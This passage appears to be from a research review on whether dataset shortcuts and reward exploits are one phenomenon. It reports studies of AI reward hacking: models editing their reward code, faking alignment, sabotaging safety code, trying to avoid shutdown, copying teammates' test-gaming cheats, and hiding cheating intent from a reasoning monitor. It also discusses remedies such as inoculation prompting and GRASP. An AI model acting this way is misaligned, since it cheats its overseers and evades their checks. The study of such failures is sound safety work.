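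The failure has features of both a dataset shortcut and an exploit of the training signal. Within one task, a train's name predicts its direction perfectly but has nothing to do with the rule. Renaming the trains breaks this link, much as moving the stars and moons broke the link between position and shape. A list of trains by name is even narrower than a dataset shortcut and resembles memorisation, because it would also fail on new trains of the same kind.

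The habit of writing lists, however, succeeds in any new task with the same verifier. The habit is an exploit because the model receives full reward for an answer that is not a rule. No earlier network had to learn a shortcut for this to happen. The same failure looks like a dataset failure in the answer and an exploit in the policy that produced it. Of the cases considered here, this one most supports the view that dataset shortcuts and exploits are one phenomenon.

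### Lucky answers

A verifier can also reward bad reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. This is common when a question has few possible answers. If a model can solve 40% of a set of five-option questions and guesses on the rest, it will get 52% right, and 23% of its rewards will go to guesses. If the questions are true or false, it will get 70% right, and 43% of its rewards will go to guesses.

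Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, studied this problem with multiple-choice logic questions from AR-LSAT, a dataset based on the American law school admission test. Partway through reinforcement learning, their model got 45.6% of the test questions right. After that, its training accuracy rose sharply, but its test accuracy fell to 44.3%. The test had only 230 questions, so this is a drop of about three questions.

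The researchers then returned to the earlier version of the model, collected correct answers from it and tried to remove those with faulty reasoning. For each answer, they calculated how the model's weights would have to change to make the written reasoning more likely. They used these changes to sort the answers into two groups, and a stronger language model inspected 16 examples from each to identify the group with faulty reasoning. Training on the other group raised test accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 48.3% for a random selection of correct answers. The difference of about 12 questions suggests that rewarding correct answers with faulty reasoning does some harm.

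A reliable cue had a much larger effect. In another of their experiments, each mathematics problem came with a number that looked like an identifier but was the correct answer. A model trained on these prompts could genuinely solve only 5.7% of the test problems, while one trained on clean prompts could solve 48.4%.

Wang, Pham and colleagues call both problems reward hacking. But a lucky answer is still correct, so it counts as an exploit only if the target includes sound reasoning. A blind guess is not a dataset shortcut, because it relies on no cue. The models trained by Mishra and colleagues did use a dataset shortcut, because they favoured an option that was correct more often than the others. Luck alone belongs to neither category, but it lets faulty reasoning earn some of the reward that should go only to sound reasoning, which makes other failures easier to learn.

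### Labels that misstate the target

A plain classifier can also receive credit for wrong answers. Suppose a company trains a classifier on its past hiring decisions to predict which applicants would do a job well. The managers favoured certain universities, which 500 of the 1,000 past applicants had attended. Of those 500, 300 would have done well, and the managers hired all of them along with 50 who would not have. Of the other 500, 200 would have done well, but the managers hired only the 100 of these who had a personal referral.

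| Rule | Matches the past decisions | Matches the applicants' ability |
|---|---|---|
| Hire those who would do well | 85% | 100% |
| Hire everyone from a favoured university | 75% | 60% |
| Decide as the managers did | 100% | 85% |

These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever labels record somebody's decision and the developers want something else. The university is a cue because it matches ability in 60% of cases. A classifier that relies on it alone has a dataset shortcut. It also receives credit for wrong answers on 150 applicants, the 50 poor ones the managers hired and the 100 good ones they rejected. A perfect judge would withdraw that credit, so the classifier also has an exploit.

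The managers' mistakes were already in the file, so the classifier, unlike the robot arm, did not have to discover them by trial and error or change its own data. Like the boat-race agent, though, it had a training signal that favours an unintended rule over the intended one. If a classifier began with the first rule in the table, training would push it towards the third. Most people would call this problem biased data rather than reward hacking.

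If the managers had made no mistakes, the university rule would have matched 60% of both their decisions and the applicants' abilities, and it would have been an ordinary dataset shortcut. Each wrong label that fits the cue adds one undeserved credit, so the shortcut becomes an exploit by degrees, with no natural cutoff. Large datasets usually contain some wrong labels, so many dataset shortcuts probably earn a little undeserved credit.

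Wrong labels can do damage even when nobody is training a network. Wahi reports an incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt.

Such failures can also affect reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats the gap between people's labels and their intentions as a separate source of over-optimisation, which its experiments could not measure because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer in a training pair used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. If the developers also wanted lists in those cases, the labels were right, and a reward model that favours lists everywhere has learned a dataset shortcut. If people chose some of those answers only because the lists looked well organised, the reward model was also given credit for matching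 wrong labels, before reinforcement learning of the policy began.

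## Do the two spread and respond to correction in the same way?

If dataset shortcuts and exploits are one phenomenon, they should do similar damage outside the task that produced them, and similar remedies should work on both. The damage seems different at first. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite recent evidence that reward hacking generalises widely. A network that relies on a hospital marker, by contrast, seems to do no harm beyond wrong diagnoses.

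### What a shortcut does outside its task

A classifier that depends on a cue gives wrong answers when the cue disappears or turns up in the wrong place. The damage is limited because a classifier can only output its labels. A misleading hospital marker can change only the pneumonia network's estimate of pneumonia.

Language models can produce almost any text, so their shortcuts can have stranger effects. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, an open language model, to its published training data. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on many small datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. One of Tülu 3's datasets had about 250 prompts asking when someone invented something they hadn't invented, with answers that corrected the mistake. Tülu 3 learned to object to questions phrased that way. When a user asks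 when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it can wrongly reply that he didn't invent it.

In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of prompts had formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In that dataset, 65% of answers used SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their content, Tülu 3 used SymPy 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

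In another test, the researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a dataset that asks for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, hardly changed.

These failures have the same structure as dataset shortcuts, and they spread well beyond the original topics. But the misplaced behaviour is still what the data taught, such as objecting or answering briefly. Murray and colleagues add that the correct rule is less well defined here than in classification, because the data shows that a model should sometimes object but rarely shows where it should stop.

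### From exploits to other misconduct

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that exploits lead to different and worse behaviour. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, at first by flattering a user's political views and later by falsifying checklists. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14%), while a model without the training never did in 100,000. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made this rarer but did not stop it.

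*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained models on about one thousand examples of harmless cheating, in which an assistant satisfied a crude scoring rule on small tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then cheated in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave dangerous advice and tried to avoid being shut down. However, the models learned by imitating written examples rather than by discovering an exploit and being rewarded for it.

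Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) is closer to ordinary practice. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from the company's own training. They first told the model about possible cheats, through documents or prompts, so the study does not show how often a model would find them unaided. After learning to cheat, the model also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time.

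Researchers call this pattern emergent misalignment, meaning broad misconduct that follows training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Later safety training removed only part of the misconduct in Anthropic's model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

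In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report a milder result. Reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. Their definition of misalignment required malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. This stricter measure may explain part of the difference in results, though the models and training tasks also differed.

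The same researchers did find broad misalignment when they trained a reasoning model with a grader that rewarded bad advice on topics such as law and car maintenance. The behavior a flawed reward encourages may therefore matter more than whether the reward is flawed. Bad advice can hurt the person who asked for it, while a program that passes a faulty test doesn't necessarily hurt anyone.

Cheating can also spread when no exploit is rewarded, as it did in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. Anthropic found that training a model on documents that merely discuss reward hacking can be enough to make it cheat.

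### Cheating that spreads without training

Cheating can also pass from one language model to another without any change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents wrote code for problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade special-casing and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected" by an automatic check.

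The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had in view | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
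| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Cheating partly carried over to new problems. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

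According to Vaid, the "accepted" label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may simply supply a method that works. Both explanations have some support. When single agents saw a working cheat with no author or label, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. When single agents saw the sentence about acceptance but no example of a cheat, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

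A warning from an honest agent helped most before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had accepted it.

By the definitions used here, this is task gaming, since the agents received no training signal. The result shows that cheating can spread by example, but gives little evidence about whether exploits spread more readily than shortcuts. Language models tend to copy any solution they see in their prompts, so the agents might also have copied a teammate's harmless shortcut. Vaid tested only cheats, on programming problems with one faulty test, and planted the first cheat in most experiments.

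A group of theorem-proving agents at DeepMind provides a less controlled example. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. An exploit in such a library becomes an example for other agents, and if developers later train on the library, the exploit becomes part of a dataset. Vaid considers it an open question whether that would cause lasting misalignment.

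### The kind of failure or the kind of model?

Comparing the pneumonia network with Anthropic's coding model changes two things at once, the failure and the system. Separating them gives four cases.

| | Small network trained for one task | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset shortcut | The pneumonia network misdiagnoses patients at a new hospital | Tülu 3 denies true facts because of how a question is phrased |
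| Exploit | The boat circles in its lagoon | Anthropic's model cheats on code and then sabotages other work |

The boat exploited its reward as thoroughly as any language model, but it could only steer, so no wider misconduct followed. Much of the apparent difference in how shortcuts and exploits spread therefore comes from what a system can do and what it already knows. In language models, shortcuts spread too, though Tülu 3's errors are less serious than sabotage.

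*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains emergent misalignment itself as shortcut learning. Its main case is the insecure-code dataset on which Betley and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025. The examples in that dataset came from a prompt asking for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. Every example therefore taught both a task (writing insecure code) and a persona (somebody who means harm), and nothing in the data separated the two.

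They write the model's answer as a mixture over the personas it might adopt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ<sub>persona</sub> P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt).

Suppose a model's malicious persona gives harmful answers half the time and its other personas never do. If training raises the probability of the malicious persona from 0.1% to 20% on every prompt, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.05% to 10%, even on prompts that have nothing to do with code. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how one narrow dataset could affect everything a model writes.

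If this is right, a correlation can spread without misconduct. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested this by training a model on financial advice from Reddit that leaned to the political right. The model also moved to the right on political topics unrelated to finance, even though no evaluator had rewarded a failed answer.

The closest thing to an experiment that holds the model fixed comes from Betley and colleagues, who trained the same model on two versions of the insecure code. The answers were identical, but in the second version the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. They found broad misconduct after training on the first version and none after training on the second, so the difference must come from the requests.

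Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the second version gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of ordinary questions when the prompt, like the training prompts, mentioned class materials and legitimate purposes. GPT-4o showed little of this effect. The simple form of the persona account, in which the persona affects every prompt, does not predict this result. The account is consistent with the result if the model learned when to adopt a persona as well as how often.

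None of these experiments trains one copy of a language model on a dataset shortcut and another on a comparable exploit, then measures how far each spreads. Without that comparison, the contrast between sabotage and wrong diagnoses is poor evidence that shortcuts and exploits are different phenomena, because the models and their training data also differed. The sabotage came from a language model that learned to cheat after training on a lot of text about cheating, while the wrong diagnoses came from a network that was trained only on X-rays and relied on a metal token.

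### Better feedback or more varied data?

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who defined goal misgeneralization, has proposed that developers fix the feedback used in training if it was bad. If the feedback was good but the system generalised badly, he suggests varying the training data or otherwise changing how the system generalises. On this view, exploits and dataset shortcuts would need different treatment.

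For shortcuts, most of the evidence suggests that correcting the training data helps. Randomly placed coins helped the CoinRun agent, and balanced data helped Tülu 3. When Murray and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 with fewer examples that rejected false inventions, or more that confirmed true ones, it denied fewer true facts. It still rejected more than 90% of the false claims in every case, so it kept the intended skill.

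For exploits, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, offer a way to improve the feedback without starting again. They keep the developers' proxy reward and add a learned correction *g*:

repaired reward = proxy reward + *g*.

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. People then compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and a network learns a correction, *g*, from their choices. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points for flipping a brick and 6 for a clumsy lift, but people prefer the lift. The correction could add more than 4 points to the lift or take more than 4 from the flip. The method favours taking points away, because most known exploits come from rewards that are too high. It also avoids changing the proxy where its rankings already match people's preferences.

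In simulations from Pan and colleagues, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a whole reward from preferences, and needed far fewer comparisons. The choices in these tests came from a formula applied to the true reward, not from real people, whose choices might be less consistent. The method also combines Shah's two remedies, since each round provides better feedback and applies it to new behaviour that the previous reward encouraged. Feedback limited to the original behaviour might never have covered the exploit.

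Better feedback can also change an exploit without removing it. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, which penalised models for revealing an intention to cheat, strongly optimised models kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Better feedback can also correct a dataset shortcut. By Shah's rule, the language model that searched the web in response to an irrelevant tag needed more varied questions, but a penalty for unnecessary searches almost eliminated the shortcut. The distinction between fixing the data and fixing the feedback is also less clear for reward models, because training a reward model on more varied data improves the feedback it gives the policy.

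Adding good data is much less reliable when the bad data stays in the training set. OpenAI's Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and got a similar result on the standard questions. But when they asked GPT-4o to format its answers as Python strings, like the code it had trained on, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

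Mixing the good and bad data from the start left a larger problem. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o seemed almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string. In another experiment, the model was trained on ordinary recipes and fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. Its answers to "I feel bored on a road trip" were harmless, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

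The extra data had taught the model in which contexts to behave well. In effect, its broad misconduct now depended on a cue, so a test without that cue could no longer detect it. Testing a classifier on data from its original hospital has the same familiar weakness, except that here an attempted remedy created the cue.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, called GRASP, changes neither the data nor the labels. It first trains a model normally and finds the strongest single direction in which each part of the network changed, described by two vectors *u* and *v*. They argue that this direction represents the unwanted persona, because the persona is the same in every example while the task varies. The method then discards the trained model and starts again, removing that direction from every update *G*:

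*G* − ⟨*G*, *uv*<sup>T</sup>⟩ *uv*<sup>T</sup>,

where the angle brackets measure how much of the update lies along the direction. The model keeps whatever it already knew about the persona but can't easily learn to rely on it more.

This removed all the measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code and preserved 98% of what it had learned about the task. It also reduced misalignment from bad medical advice about fivefold and more than halved the political drift from the financial advice. No developer would want an assistant to write insecure code or give bad medical advice, so a remedy aimed at generalisation worked even though the training examples were bad. The remedy depends on the unwanted trait being more uniform and more surprising to the model than the task. A varied set of cheats, or a cue that the model already predicted, might not meet that condition.

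### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting also leaves the bad examples in place. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when they deploy the model. A model that cheats when the prompt asks it to is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat when nobody asks.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on both kinds of failure. They first trained a small Qwen model on programs that returned a fixed value to pass a visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that worked only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

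The second experiment had correct labels. The researchers trained a Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training reviews so that every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and all the others scored 0, 1 or 2. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher restored most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Naming an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

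The same remedy therefore reduced both a cheat learned by imitation and a dataset shortcut. This is the best evidence here that a finding about one failure can carry over to the other. However, the experiments used different models, and neither involved reinforcement learning, so the cheating model copied examples instead of discovering an exploit through reward. The method requires developers to know what they want to prevent, and longer training may weaken it. It also made two of the six models more willing to misbehave on request.

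*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* applies a related idea to flawed training signals. The model produces answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompts had permitted it. This reduced flattery, special-casing and tampering with evaluation code, without any correction to the reward. The paper warns that doing the reverse, generating answers under prompts that encourage misbehaviour and then training on them without the encouragement, strongly induces misbehaviour. The experiment with perfect labels used this reversed procedure, which is how honest solutions produced a cheating model.

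Anthropic's production study supplies the missing test with reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in that study by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude. The model could still cheat on the coding tasks and receive the reward, but cheating led to less other misconduct. Anthropic attributes this to the instruction breaking an association between cheating and bad character that the model had learned from ordinary text.

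Inoculation creates a shortcut of its own, because the instruction accompanies every training example of the bad behaviour and so becomes a cue for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When given no instruction, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time, while most of the inoculated models rarely or never did. When given the training instruction, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares most of the wording but has the opposite meaning.

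Training conditions closer to Anthropic's reduced the problem. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers and then given the inoculating instruction. Its responses were misaligned 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they were its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These experiments imitated parts of reinforcement learning without running it, so how far such triggers survive in production training remains unknown.
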